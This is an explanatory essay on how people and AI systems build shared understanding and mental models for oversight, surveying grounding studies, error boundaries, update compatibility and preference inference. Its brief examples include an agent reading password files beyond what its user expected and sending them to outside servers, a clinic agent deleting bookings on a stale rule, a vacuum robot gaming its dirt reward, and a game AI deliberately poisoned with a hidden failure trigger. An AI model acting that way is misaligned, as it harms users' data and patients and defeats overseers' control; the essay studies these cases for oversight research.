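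Training seems to be part of the cause. In an experiment with Mistral 7B, a small open model, training on example answers had no clear effect on grounding. Further training on pairs of answers, one marked as better, made the model's grounding acts agree less with people's, probably because 18.4 per cent of the rejected answers contained a question but only 13.8 per cent of the preferred ones did. Instructions alone worked poorly. Telling GPT-3.5 to ask more raised the share of its emotional-support messages with follow-up questions from 11 to 42 per cent, well above the human rate of 28 per cent. Its clarifying questions were no more likely than chance to come where people asked them.

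Those results come from simulated conversations and from models that have long been superseded. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compares logs of real conversations between people and OpenAI's models, from the WildChat and Bing Chat collections, with conversations in which a person played the assistant. In the conversations with models, users asked for clarification three times as often as the models did (6 per cent of turns against 2 per cent) and followed up about sixteen times as often. The models gave more than the user had asked for in 45 per cent of their turns, compared with 5 per cent for human assistants. They also produced too many acknowledgements, which can make a user think the model has understood when it hasn't.

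The human assistants also clarified in only 2 per cent of their turns, so the models asked no less often than people in the same role. But users had to correct the models more often. Repairs made up 18 per cent of user turns with a model, against 3 per cent with a human assistant. The models therefore seem to have asked too little given how often misunderstandings arose, although the comparison is rough because the tasks in the collections differ. Misunderstandings also clustered. In WildChat, 12 per cent of opening turns signalled a misunderstanding, but after one such turn the chance that the next would do so was 30 per cent. Unrepaired misunderstandings may lead to more of them, or some requests may just be hard, and the two explanations can't be separated using the logs.

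Shaikh and colleagues also used WildChat to build RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 opening requests. For each one, the right response is a clarifying question, a follow-up question or neither. Seven models, the newest of which were o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.5, were right 23 per cent of the time on average, below the 33 per cent expected from guessing. They scored below chance because they nearly always answered without asking a question. They were right on 96 per cent of the requests that needed no question, but asked the right kind of question for only 2 per cent of the others.

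A simple fix raised the small model Llama 3.1 8B's score on RIFTS to 54 per cent. A second model predicted from each request whether the user would run into trouble, and if so, the researchers added an instruction to ask the user a question. Llama could evidently ask questions once it was told when to. The size of the gain is less certain, because predictive models of the same type had also selected the benchmark's requests, and they predicted users' reactions only modestly well (0.61 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5). Some of the answers that RIFTS requires are also debatable. For example, a model that answers "What causes tailbone pain?" by simply listing the common causes is marked wrong.

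### A puzzle with and without a shared view

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) uses a task that a pair will fail if they don't understand each other, which counting questions can't show. A Helper sees a target pattern of four pieces. A Worker has 24 pieces, some of them confusingly alike, and must rebuild the pattern from the Helper's written instructions. The same pieces are used in four successive puzzles, so a pair can save effort by agreeing on names for them. In half of the pairs, the Helper also received a snapshot of the Worker's progress with each message.

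Poelitz and colleagues report that in earlier studies of human pairs doing similar tasks, a shared view of the work let people finish with fewer words, and seeing the work was often more useful than seeing the partner's face. When researchers restricted the view, pairs compensated by describing and checking more.

Researchers from Microsoft Research and Harvard paired 40 participants with GPT-4.1, which played the Helper for half of them and the Worker for the rest. Pairs with a shared view of the work produced significantly more exact solutions. Accuracy did not improve from one puzzle to the next in either condition. Pairs without a shared view did not compensate for its absence as human pairs do. They used about as many words as pairs with a shared view, and when the human was the Helper, they clarified and repaired less.

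There are possible reasons for this in the logs. One participant, working without a shared view, asked GPT-4.1 "is that right?" It replied that it couldn't see the board and went straight on to the next piece. In another pair, the participant corrected the way GPT-4.1 had turned a piece, but GPT-4.1 placed the same piece wrongly again in the next puzzle. People shortened their descriptions, while GPT-4.1 kept repeating phrases like "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern". Some participants even took up GPT-4.1's numerical labels for the pieces, which are hard to remember, so it was mostly the humans who adapted. Participants asked fewer questions as time went on, and Poelitz and colleagues speculate that they gave up because GPT-4.1 did not build on the answers. When an overseer stops asking questions, it may therefore be because they have learned how the agent works or because they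 have found that asking doesn't help.

This study was small, with ten participants for each combination of role and view, and it tested only one older model. The researchers did not test human pairs, so their comparison with human behaviour relies on earlier experiments, many of which used speech. They expect newer models to behave differently and suggest using the puzzle to test this. They also cite evidence that models trained to do more grounding collaborate better, and note that Microsoft's Copilot Researcher already starts by asking clarifying questions. However, better models may not be enough, because in a 2016 experiment the researchers describe, people were less willing to repair a misunderstanding when they believed their partner was an AI.

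### Why common ground lapses in long tasks

Agents now work for days from stored files, and the meaning of a file can change while everyone still has access to it. Suppose the clinic manager saves her agreement with the agent as a standing rule to clear cancelled bookings every Friday. Two months later, the receptionists start marking a booking as "cancelled" when a doctor is ill and the patient is waiting for a new date. The rule's wording is the same, and the manager and the agent could both quote it. The next Friday, the agent deletes the bookings of the patients who are waiting. Like Bob with the early edition of the newspaper, the agent is relying on outdated information, but in its case there was never an updated version to read.

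Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, call what failed here coordination continuity, the extent to which collaborators keep a workable basis for acting together as the work moves on. They describe a cycle:

1. **Build.** The parties establish enough agreement to act on, though not necessarily full consensus.
2. **Act.** They act on it, which changes the work.
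3. **Drift.** Their interpretations move apart. This can be harmless or even useful, until the differences lead to incompatible actions.
4. **Rebuild.** They renew the basis for the next step.

It is hard to know when to rebuild common ground, because the text of a stored goal or plan may not show its status, such as whether it is still current and whether everyone still accepts it. Lindley and colleagues propose that systems prompt people to check this at "consequential moments", when an action depends on something whose status is uncertain and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread, as with deleting the bookings. Checking before every step would take too much attention. Limiting checks to these moments amounts to a grounding criterion for stored agreements.

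Three cases from 2026 informed the framework. In the first, a small scientific team had its agent put questions to the group one at a time before starting an analysis, and one question drew three different answers from three colleagues. The discussion that settled such differences was often missing from the agent's files, so whoever took over the work could see what the team had decided but not why. In the second, members of a machine-learning research team began working toward different objectives between fortnightly reviews while believing they shared the same one, and agents made this worse by producing more than anyone could keep up with. The third case was the Microsoft authors' own shared repository, which held 186 meeting transcripts, but the goals that its agents consulted first were sometimes out of date.

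Writing more down has limits as a remedy. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gloaguen and others of context files, which give coding agents standing information about a software project. The files raised the cost of running the agents and did not generally improve their success. That result concerns coding tasks, not agreements between people and agents, but it suggests that an agent can have more context without being any better at using it. There is less evidence for the cycle itself. Lindley and colleagues present the cases as illustrations and say that nobody has yet tested the framework on new work. Two of the cases had only four and seven participants, and AI tools helped to analyse the interviews.

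### Signs of grounding without common ground

One could object that none of this is common ground. Poelitz and colleagues acknowledge that a language model can converge on a partner's wording without any shared plan or goal, merely because words already in a conversation tend to recur in what the model writes next. Shaikh and colleagues say in their 2025 paper that they use the vocabulary of grounding as a tool for analysis and do not claim that models genuinely understand.

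The objection that a model has no conscious knowledge doesn't matter for oversight, because a representation in the sense used here need not be conscious. The clinic manager needs the agent to delete the right bookings, whether or not it is conscious. The more serious version of the objection is that a model's paraphrase may be weaker evidence than a person's. Someone who can restate an instruction will usually act on it, but a model trained on human conversation may restate an instruction without then following it, as GPT-4.1 did when it accepted a correction and then repeated the mistake. Acknowledgements are the weakest evidence, since models give them so freely. A specific commitment that the overseer can check, such as the one about the four bookings, is stronger evidence, and later behaviour that respects the agreement is stronger still.

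Good joint performance doesn't prove that common ground produced it. *Unconfounding Common Ground* proposes a strict test for experiments on people: keep the information constant and vary only whether it is common ground. The puzzle study was not designed to meet this test. Its shared view gave the Helper facts about the board that other Helpers lacked, so those pairs may have done better simply because the Helper knew more.

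An experimenter could apply the test to the clinic's agent by telling it in every trial that the meaning of "cancelled" has changed, but telling it in only half the trials that the manager knows. If the agent uses something like common ground, it should raise the change with a manager who hasn't heard about it and proceed with the work for one who has.

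## What the overseer must know about the AI

Grounding settles what a particular instruction means, but an overseer also needs expectations about cases she has never discussed with the system. She can base them on its mechanism, such as what data its engineers used and how it turns an input into an output, or on its behaviour, which includes what it will do and where it goes wrong. People often know one without the other. A recruiter may know that a hiring tool is a neural network that learned from video interviews but not know that it underrates quiet applicants. A colleague who has only noticed that quiet applicants keep dropping off the list is better placed to correct the error.

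### Mechanism and behaviour

Knowing how a system works is most useful in situations that nobody has seen it handle. Someone who knows that the wolf classifier relies on snow can predict that it will mistake a husky in snow for a wolf, an error that its perfect record gives no reason to expect. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a proposal for a research workshop, cite evidence that understanding a system's inner workings can improve people's performance, learning and retention.

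Such understanding may also make an overseer less careful. In *From Use to Oversight*, 48 people wrote a cover letter with a writing assistant that occasionally made ungrammatical suggestions. Participants first read one of several descriptions of the assistant. Those whose description explained its structure understood it better and found it more usable, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. Because the researchers had written the bad suggestions in advance, participants could not have identified them from any explanation of the mechanism, and the explanation may have made them overconfident. With so few participants and one short task, the study is a reason for caution but does not establish a general effect.

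*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study in which knowing the conditions of failure was more useful. The researchers "poisoned" a game-playing AI so that it failed in specific situations. Under one rule, it stopped attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of Marines. Players who understood the rule knew when to switch the AI off. They could also keep it useful by positioning their units to draw enemies out of that quadrant.

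What an overseer needs to know depends on what she can do about a mistake. If she can only accept or reject an output, she needs to know where the system is likely to be wrong. If she can change the circumstances, it also helps to know what triggers the failure. An engineer who has to repair the system needs to understand its mechanism, and so does a regulator deciding whether it is safe in a setting where it has no track record. Most people who supervise a system in daily use do neither job, so they mainly need to know how it behaves.

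### Learning where a system fails

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied how people learn which cases an AI system gets right and which it gets wrong. They call the division between these cases the error boundary. Formally, it is a function that assigns "true" to an input if the system's output for it is correct and "false" if it isn't. The user's mental model is also a function, which assigns "true" to the inputs on which she trusts the system. Where the two functions differ, she either accepts a wrong output or does unnecessary work to replace a right one.

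In their experiments, online workers decided whether objects on a simulated assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. A worker who accepted the advice earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could instead press a "compute" button, which always gave the correct answer but earned nothing. The researchers had generated the correct answers at random, so workers could not learn to judge the objects themselves and could earn money only by learning when to trust Marvin. One worker played a version in which Marvin failed on every small circle. She soon learned to override it on small red circles but kept losing money on small blue ones. She made most of her mistakes in the first 45 rounds or so, before she worked out that colour didn't matter.

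Bansal and colleagues made the boundary simpler or more complex by changing the rule behind Marvin's errors. Workers earned more when Marvin failed on one combination of features, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. Earnings also generally fell when the objects had more visible features, which gave workers more possible rules to consider.

The researchers varied randomness by changing how reliably the rule predicted an error. In the version with no randomness, Marvin failed on every object that fitted the rule and on no others. In two other versions, it failed on 85 or 70 per cent of the objects that fitted the rule and never on the rest. In these three versions, the share of workers choosing the best action rose during the game. In a fourth version, Marvin failed on 85 per cent of the objects that fitted the rule and 15 per cent of those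 that didn't, and the share stayed close to half. Each condition had 25 workers, and the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove spam. This may also have removed honest workers who never found the rule, so the results could make learning look easier than it is.

Scattered errors also make a boundary less valuable to someone who has learned it. In the cleanest version, a worker who knew the boundary would earn 4 cents on every object outside it. If Marvin failed on 15 per cent of those objects, she would earn an average of 1 cent on each (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16).

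Bansal and colleagues found that equally accurate systems can make better or worse teams. They infer from this that a slightly less accurate system can sometimes be the better choice, though they did not test it here. The game's payoffs show how this could happen. Suppose a regular system is right on 80 per cent of objects and always fails on the other 20 per cent, which are small circles. An erratic system is right on 90 per cent, with its errors scattered at random. Over 100 objects, a worker who knows the regular system's boundary accepts its 80 correct answers and uses the compute button, which earns nothing, for the rest. She earns $3.20. With the erratic system, she can do no better than accept every answer, gaining $3.60 and losing $1.60, for a total of $2.00. The erratic system would have to be right 96 per cent of the time to match the regular one. However, this calculation ignores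 the money she lost while learning the boundary. Work outside the game also seldom offers anything like the compute button, since a check such as a doctor's second look takes time and may be wrong too.

Errors can also seem random because the overseer can't see what the system is responding to. Two patients may look alike to a doctor but differ in a laboratory value that the software uses. Showing her that value could make the errors predictable, but each extra feature makes the error boundary harder to learn. Designers therefore have to choose which features are worth showing.

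### When an update breaks the user's model

An update can make an AI more accurate overall but leave its overseer wrong about when to trust it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts which patients will have to return to hospital. The software is 95 per cent accurate, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98 per cent accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. She doesn't know this, so she may act on the mistakes.

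To measure how far an update preserves what users have learned, the researchers define a compatibility score:

C = (cases that both versions get right) ÷ (cases that the old version gets right)

A score of 1 means that the update has introduced no new errors. Suppose the doctor has 1,000 patients, of whom 300 are elderly. The old version is right about all 300 and about 650 of the 700 younger patients. She accepts its predictions for the elderly and checks all the others, and suppose she catches every mistake she checks for. Three possible updates are equally accurate but affect her differently:

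| Version | Correct predictions | Compatibility score | Mistakes the doctor accepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old version | 950 | – | 0 |
| Update A: wrong about 20 elderly patients | 980 | 930 ÷ 950 = 0.98 | 20 |
| Update B: wrong about 20 younger patients whom the old version also got wrong | 980 | 950 ÷ 950 = 1.00 | 0 |
| Update C: wrong about 20 younger patients whom the old version got right | 980 | 930 ÷ 950 = 0.98 | 0 |

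Update A makes the software more accurate but the doctor's decisions worse. Update C has the same score but does no harm, because its new errors are in cases she still checks. The score counts all new errors equally, so it can't distinguish A from C. Bansal and colleagues therefore also define a "locally compatible" update, which adds no errors where a particular user trusts the system. C meets this condition for this doctor, but A doesn't. A developer with thousands of users can rarely find out what each one trusts, which is why the score covers all cases. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) proposes fitting updates to individual users, though the benefit varied widely from user to user.

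Bansal and colleagues tested updates in the assembly-line game by raising Marvin's accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent after 75 of the 150 rounds. For some workers, the new errors were a subset of the old ones (for example, Marvin had failed on all blue squares and now failed only on small ones), and their performance improved. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously got right. These workers did worse than workers who kept the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn the boundary again. Their performance eventually stabilised, so the harm from an incompatible update depends partly on how long people have to adjust before the next one.

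Ordinary training can produce very incompatible updates. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to predict reoffending, loan default and death in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The later versions performed better, but their compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At the lowest score, the new version was wrong on 60 per cent of the cases that the old one had got right. This jump in training data is probably more disruptive than most commercial updates. Developers can reduce the problem by adding a penalty during training for errors on cases that the old version got right. Initial increases in the penalty improved compatibility with little loss of performance, but very high compatibility came with a larger loss.

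### What people infer about language models

Marvin judged objects with a few visible features, but a language model answers questions about almost anything, so no user can find its error boundary by testing every question. People see a few answers and guess how well the model will do on other questions. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls this the human generalisation function. Its input is a question and a model's answer, and its output is a person's belief about whether the same model will answer another question correctly.

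Researchers collected 18,972 examples of how people revise their beliefs about a language model, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks in subjects ranging from mathematics to law. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise their estimate. Most random pairs of questions led to no revision, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to cause one. BERT, a small language model, learned to predict these revisions with an AUC of 0.81. AUC is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen pair that changed people's beliefs above a randomly chosen pair that did not, so guessing scores 0.5. Predicting only from whether the earlier answer was right scored 0.60. BERT also predicted that people would revise their beliefs more often after a wrong answer (46 per cent of the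 time) than after a right one (32 per cent).

These inferences would be reasonable about a person, since an economist who can calculate a marginal propensity to consume can presumably do basic arithmetic. But when Llama-2 70B correctly answered a question about the marginal propensity to consume, participants became more confident that it would solve an arithmetic problem, which it got wrong. A model can therefore be at least as good as another on every question and still do worse in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that are perfect at arithmetic. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. If a user trusts the first only with arithmetic and the second with all mathematics, the second will make more mistakes.

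Vafa and colleagues then used BERT to estimate people's expectations of eight language models and compared these with the models' actual results. When right and wrong answers were weighted equally, GPT-4's results fitted the expectations best, scoring 0.569 out of 1. When the weighting reflected a cautious user, who would rely on a model only if at least 99 per cent sure of it, GPT-4 scored lowest at 0.379, just below the small model Alpaca at 0.392. This is weak evidence that more capable models mislead cautious users more, because the gap is narrow and the estimates covered only expectations formed after seeing a single earlier answer.

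A model's own confidence can be a better guide to its errors than a reader's impression. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to each judge 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, estimating the probability that each answer was right. Many of the answers came with explanations. The models' confidence, calculated from the probabilities they assigned to possible answers, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78. For people who had read the models' ordinary explanations, the AUC was only 0.59 to 0.60. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

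Part of this gap comes from wording. In a second experiment, the models expressed low, medium or high confidence, for example by starting with "I am not sure". When the researchers kept only the judgements where this wording happened to match the model's calculated confidence, people separated right from wrong answers better than those who had read the ordinary explanations. But the matched wording did not make people's own answers to multiple-choice questions more accurate, because they could recognise a doubtful answer without knowing a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants who departed from the model's answer were right 33 per cent of the time, on questions where the model was right 39 per cent of the time. Marvin's users had the compute button for such cases. An overseer also needs something to fall back on, such as her own expertise, a colleague or a safe way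 to stop.

### What an agent can read, do and remember

Agents act on files, applications and websites, so their overseers need to know more than which answers are likely to be wrong. Sanchez and colleagues give the example of a programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read files listed in .gitignore, a list of files that Git, a program for tracking changes to code, should leave out of a project's history. Programmers often put files containing passwords on this list to avoid publishing them by accident, but the list doesn't by itself stop other programs from opening them. If the agent reads one and passes its contents to a language model on another company's servers, the programmer has unintentionally sent that company sensitive data.

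The agent may have made no mistakes in its coding task, so knowing its error boundary perfectly would not have helped. Experience might not have corrected the programmer's belief either, because she may see only working code, whereas Marvin's users lost 16 cents each time they wrongly trusted it. But she can find out what the agent is able to open much more easily than through hundreds of trials. It depends on the agent's permissions, which its developer can state and she can test with a harmless file. She can also make her belief true by blocking the agent's access to the passwords.

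Users can be wrong about what an agent does and remembers. Someone who asks for a draft may not realise that the agent can also send it. Someone who told the agent last week to leave a folder alone may assume that the rule still applies, although the agent has no record of it. Pilots have long held similar false beliefs about what an autopilot mode will do. *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams* (Narayanan and Feigh, 2025) found that mutually incompatible models made joint work worse in a decision-making experiment with a three-member human-AI team.

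It is harder to say how common such beliefs are. Sanchez and colleagues list studies from 2025 and 2026 on what users know about an agentic chatbot and how people explain long pieces of work to an AI. But they warn that results in this field are hard to compare, because researchers use methods such as interviews, drawings and prediction tests, each with its own assumptions about what a mental model is.

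### Frequent updates and irregular failures

An AI system is hardest to oversee when it changes often and its errors follow no pattern a person can see. Its overseer can't learn a clear boundary between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong, and whatever she learns may be out of date after the next update. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes telling users how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. A developer could issue new descriptions with every version so that users wouldn't have to relearn the system's behavior by trial and error. But this works only if the failures are concentrated in groups that someone can identify and describe.

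The system could also warn her when its own confidence is low. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews how well such signals identify errors in answers to factual questions, and reports AUC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. In its example, a model that cut its error rate from 25 to 5 per cent by withholding doubtful answers would also withhold more than half of its correct ones. So even a user who understood the model's confidence perfectly would have to accept many errors or lose many correct answers.

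An overseer may still manage with a cruder mental model, knowing roughly how often the system fails and how much failures and checks cost, but not which outputs are wrong. With Marvin's payoffs, accepting its advice is worthwhile as long as it is wrong less than 20 per cent of the time. If a wrong acceptance cost $4 instead of 16 cents, the limit would be about 1 per cent. A rule based on such a limit remains valid after updates as long as the error rate stays on the same side of the limit. Somebody has to measure the rate again after each update, and separately for the cases the overseer doesn't check, since the doctor's software became more dangerous while its overall error rate fell.

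Knowledge of the limits that other software enforces is more stable. If the clinic's booking system keeps deleted entries for a month, the manager can rely on that whichever language model her agent uses. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) points out that there is little research on how people cope with different kinds of errors, but the argument suggests that a stable mental model can be adequate if it includes what to check and how to undo mistakes. It can't give the overseer control over work in which checking takes too long and mistakes are irreversible. If she understood the system accurately, she would not give it that work.

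## What the AI must know about people, its limits and its surroundings

The Delft group's requirement is mutual, so the system also needs adequate representations of its overseer, of itself and of the place where it is working. Suppose the clinic manager's agent is about to move forty appointments because a doctor is ill. It needs to know whether she would want it to ask first, and whether she is free to answer. It also needs to know whether it has permission to move appointments, and whether the calendar it has open is the live one. Each of these can go wrong in its own way:

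| What the agent represents | Example of a mistake | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The manager's goals | It aims to fill gaps in the diary, but she wants urgent patients seen sooner. | Routine check-ups take the free slots. |
| Her knowledge | It assumes she knows that the doctor is ill. | Its message doesn't explain the changes, and she reverses them. |
| Her attention and capacity to intervene | It takes her silence for approval, but she is in a meeting. | Nobody checks the changes. |
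| Its authority | It treats access to the calendar as permission to change it. | It moves appointments that it should have left alone. |
| Its own limits | It doesn't register that it can't read scanned notes. | It misses a patient's need for an interpreter. |
| Its surroundings | It takes the live calendar for a test copy. | Real patients receive messages about invented appointments. |

Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, give a similar list for agents built on language models and consider most of the entries patchy in current systems. They think an agent's model of its users is implicit and partial, and that the agent works out the user's goal again each time it calls the language model instead of keeping a record of it. They base this on other people's research and ran no experiments themselves.

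Researchers have tried to fill these gaps by inferring people's goals from their behaviour, recording team knowledge as explicit data, and relying on what language models pick up in conversation.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to behave in whatever way earns the most reward, as calculated by a reward function that a programmer usually writes. The reward function is easy to get wrong. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for picking up dirt can do best by dumping the dirt and picking it up again. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program instead observes what a person does and infers the reward function that would explain it.

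The inference depends on how well the person is assumed to choose. If the system assumes that she never makes mistakes, a single slip will rule out her real goal. Many methods therefore assume that she is "noisily rational", meaning that she is more likely to choose an option the more she values it, but might choose any of them:

P(a | θ) = exp(β × Q(a, θ)) ÷ Σ exp(β × Q(a′, θ))

θ stands for her preferences, Q(a, θ) is the value of option a to someone with those preferences, and the sum covers all the options. β is how reliably she picks the best option. When β is 0 she chooses at random, and when it is high she almost always chooses the best.

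Suppose a car's navigation system must infer whether its driver prefers quiet or speed, and starts by treating the two as equally likely. A driver who prefers quiet values the country road at 2 and the motorway at 1, and a driver who prefers speed reverses these values. If β is 1, the first driver takes the country road with probability e² ÷ (e² + e¹), or 0.73, and the second with probability 0.27. After the driver takes the country road once, the system's probability that she prefers quiet rises from 0.50 to 0.73. After two such trips it is 0.88, and after ten it is above 0.9999.

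But she may prefer speed and avoid the motorway only because she wrongly believes it is closed. All ten choices would then come from one false belief, but the formula counts each as separate evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite earlier work showing that repeated mistakes make this kind of inference less accurate, because people's errors are often systematic. The navigation system would predict her route correctly every morning, so nothing would prompt it to tell her that the motorway is open.

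### When the person teaches

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identified two other problems with inverse reinforcement learning. A robot that adopted a person's reward function would want coffee for itself in the morning, instead of wanting her to have some. The method also assumes that she acts as if the robot weren't there. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it, because a learner also needs to see where the spare beans are and what to do when something goes wrong.

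They therefore describe the situation as a game for two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows her preferences. At each step, both see the state of the world, act, and see what the other did. The human has a reason to teach and the robot to learn, because both do better when the robot understands what she wants.

In one of their examples, a human and a robot make office supplies. The human goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51, and the robot initially considers every division of value between the two equally likely. If she thinks only of her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that she prefers staples, probably by a wide margin, and makes 90 of them, worth 45.90.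 If she makes one of each, she gets only 1.00 on her turn, but the robot concludes that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.10 on the robot's.

In general, the best strategies in such a game require the two players to coordinate perfectly before the human learns her preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a real system would have to deal with coordination problems. The solution therefore assumes some of the compatibility that an overseer and a system need to achieve. A robot that expects to be taught may read too much into the actions of someone who is just doing her work.

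In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a much faster way to solve these games, which also let them relax the assumption that the human is rational. In the larger problems they could then solve, the human taught the robot, which interpreted her actions as teaching. But the robot still needs some account of how her choices relate to her preferences.

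### Preferences and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't provide that account. For example, suppose the driver prefers speed but tends to choose the worse option, so that β is −1. She then takes the country road with probability 0.73, as does a driver who prefers quiet and has a β of 1. The navigation system can't tell the two drivers apart, however many journeys it observes.

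Their general argument separates a person's reward function from her "planner", which is whatever turns her preferences into behaviour, including all her biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner could ignore the reward function entirely. More data wouldn't help identify the right reward function, since the argument already assumes that the observer can predict everything she does. Which one is right also matters a great deal to her, because whatever the system does on her behalf, it does at least half as badly as the worst possible case under some reward function consistent with her behaviour.

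Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. This measure can't rule out the opposite of the true explanation, because reversing both her preferences and her planner adds almost nothing to the program's length. It also favours absurd explanations, such as that she has no preferences and acts by a fixed rule, or that she always wants to do exactly what she is doing, because these need little more than a description of her behaviour. A realistic explanation has to include the details of her biases. For example, in one experiment irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that realistic explanations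 are therefore longer than absurd ones, but they offer this only as a conjecture.

The conjecture is open to challenge. If preferences and biases produce her behaviour, describing them may be the shortest way to describe the behaviour, just as laws of motion and starting positions are a short way to describe the paths of the planets. But the reversed explanation would still be a problem, because it is about as short as the true one. A programming language designed to make the true explanation shorter would help, but its designer would already have to know which explanation was true.

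Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must share some such assumptions. Other researchers have built particular biases into the inference, such as a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. Asking the driver what she prefers also helps, but only if the system assumes that she usually means what she says, because the system must also interpret her speech as behaviour.

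The result matters for control because an overseer who stops a system could be revealing what she wants or making a mistake she would regret, and her behaviour doesn't show which. If designers want overseers to be able to correct the system, they have to decide in advance how much weight it gives to a correction, because it can't learn this by watching people.

### Explicit team models

Designers can instead write down what a system should know about its team. Gervits, Thurston and colleagues did this in the 2020 robot experiment reported in *Toward Genuine Robot Teammates* and discussed in Andrews and colleagues' review. Their software stores statements about who can do what, what each robot believes and is doing, and who outranks whom. Under one rule, if a superior proposes a goal and the robot is available for it, the robot accepts, even if it had planned to do something else. An overseer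 can inspect a rule like this before the work starts, which she can't do with a preference encoded in a neural network.

Participants in a virtual spacecraft recorded the landmarks that a rover announced, while two robots helped them repair damaged fuel tubes. The robots either shared a store of knowledge or had separate ones. Teams whose robots shared knowledge repaired 54 per cent of the damaged tubes, against 35 per cent for the other teams, and recorded the landmarks more accurately (81 per cent against 63). The participants' workload did not differ significantly. The analysis included only 26 people, after the researchers excluded eight others for not following instructions, which they judged partly from very low scores.

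The robots without shared knowledge could have done just as well if the participants had kept them up to date. Participants knew they could tell one robot what the other was doing, but they generally didn't. So a system that relies on a busy overseer to correct its picture of the situation will probably have an outdated one.

This version of the software left out the human's knowledge and goals. The framework behind it includes entries for beliefs, fatigue and workload, which a robot could use to avoid asking an exhausted paramedic to carry supplies. But someone has to define every entry and find a way to measure it. That is manageable for a spacecraft with 72 tubes but much harder for an agent that handles a manager's correspondence.

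### What language models infer about people

Language models form some picture of a user even when no one designs them to. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) say a language model is using an implicit mental model of its user when, for example, it takes into account her earlier statement that she knew nothing about gravitational waves. They contrast this with an explicit record of what she understands and what confuses her, which she could in principle read.

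*Humans' ALMANAC* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset for testing how well models infer what people are thinking during joint work. The data come from the Map Task, a classic experiment in which a Guide has a map with a route on it and a Follower has to draw the same route on a map that shows only the landmarks. The 25 pairs communicated by text, and in about half of them the Guide could also see the Follower's drawing.

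The researchers stopped participants at three points to ask about the team's goal, their partner's intentions and their own reasoning. Afterwards, participants reviewed their actions and labelled them for all three, using screenshots and their earlier answers as reminders. For example, a participant could report that their partner had understood, or that they themselves were repairing a mistake. The dataset contains 2,987 labelled actions.

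Language models were then asked to predict a participant's next labels. The table gives the results for Claude 4.6 Sonnet when the Guide could see the drawing. The last column shows roughly how often participants in the test sessions chose the most common label, with both roles combined.

| What the model predicted | Correct for Followers | Correct for Guides | Share of commonest label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
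| View of the team's goal | 75% | 48% | 57% |
| View of the partner's intentions | 76% | 51% | 71% |
| Own reasoning | 56% | 27% | 47% |

GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern. Chen and colleagues conclude that models are better at inferring shared aspects of the work than private reasoning. The results look weaker in light of the last column, because always guessing that the partner had understood would have been right about 71 per cent of the time. This comparison is only approximate, since Guides and Followers may have used the labels differently. The models also had help that an agent at work would lack, including the participant's earlier labels and a profile of the participant's attitudes to collaboration.

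The models were much worse at predicting what Guides were thinking than what Followers were thinking. This matters for oversight because an overseer is more like the Guide, who knows where the route should go and watches someone else draw it. Extra training on the dataset raised a small model's scores for Followers to between 81 and 88 per cent on the team's goal, but did little for Guides. Chen and colleagues suggest that Guides do more planning and monitoring that never appears in the conversation. An agent may therefore know least about its overseer when she is silently deciding whether to intervene.

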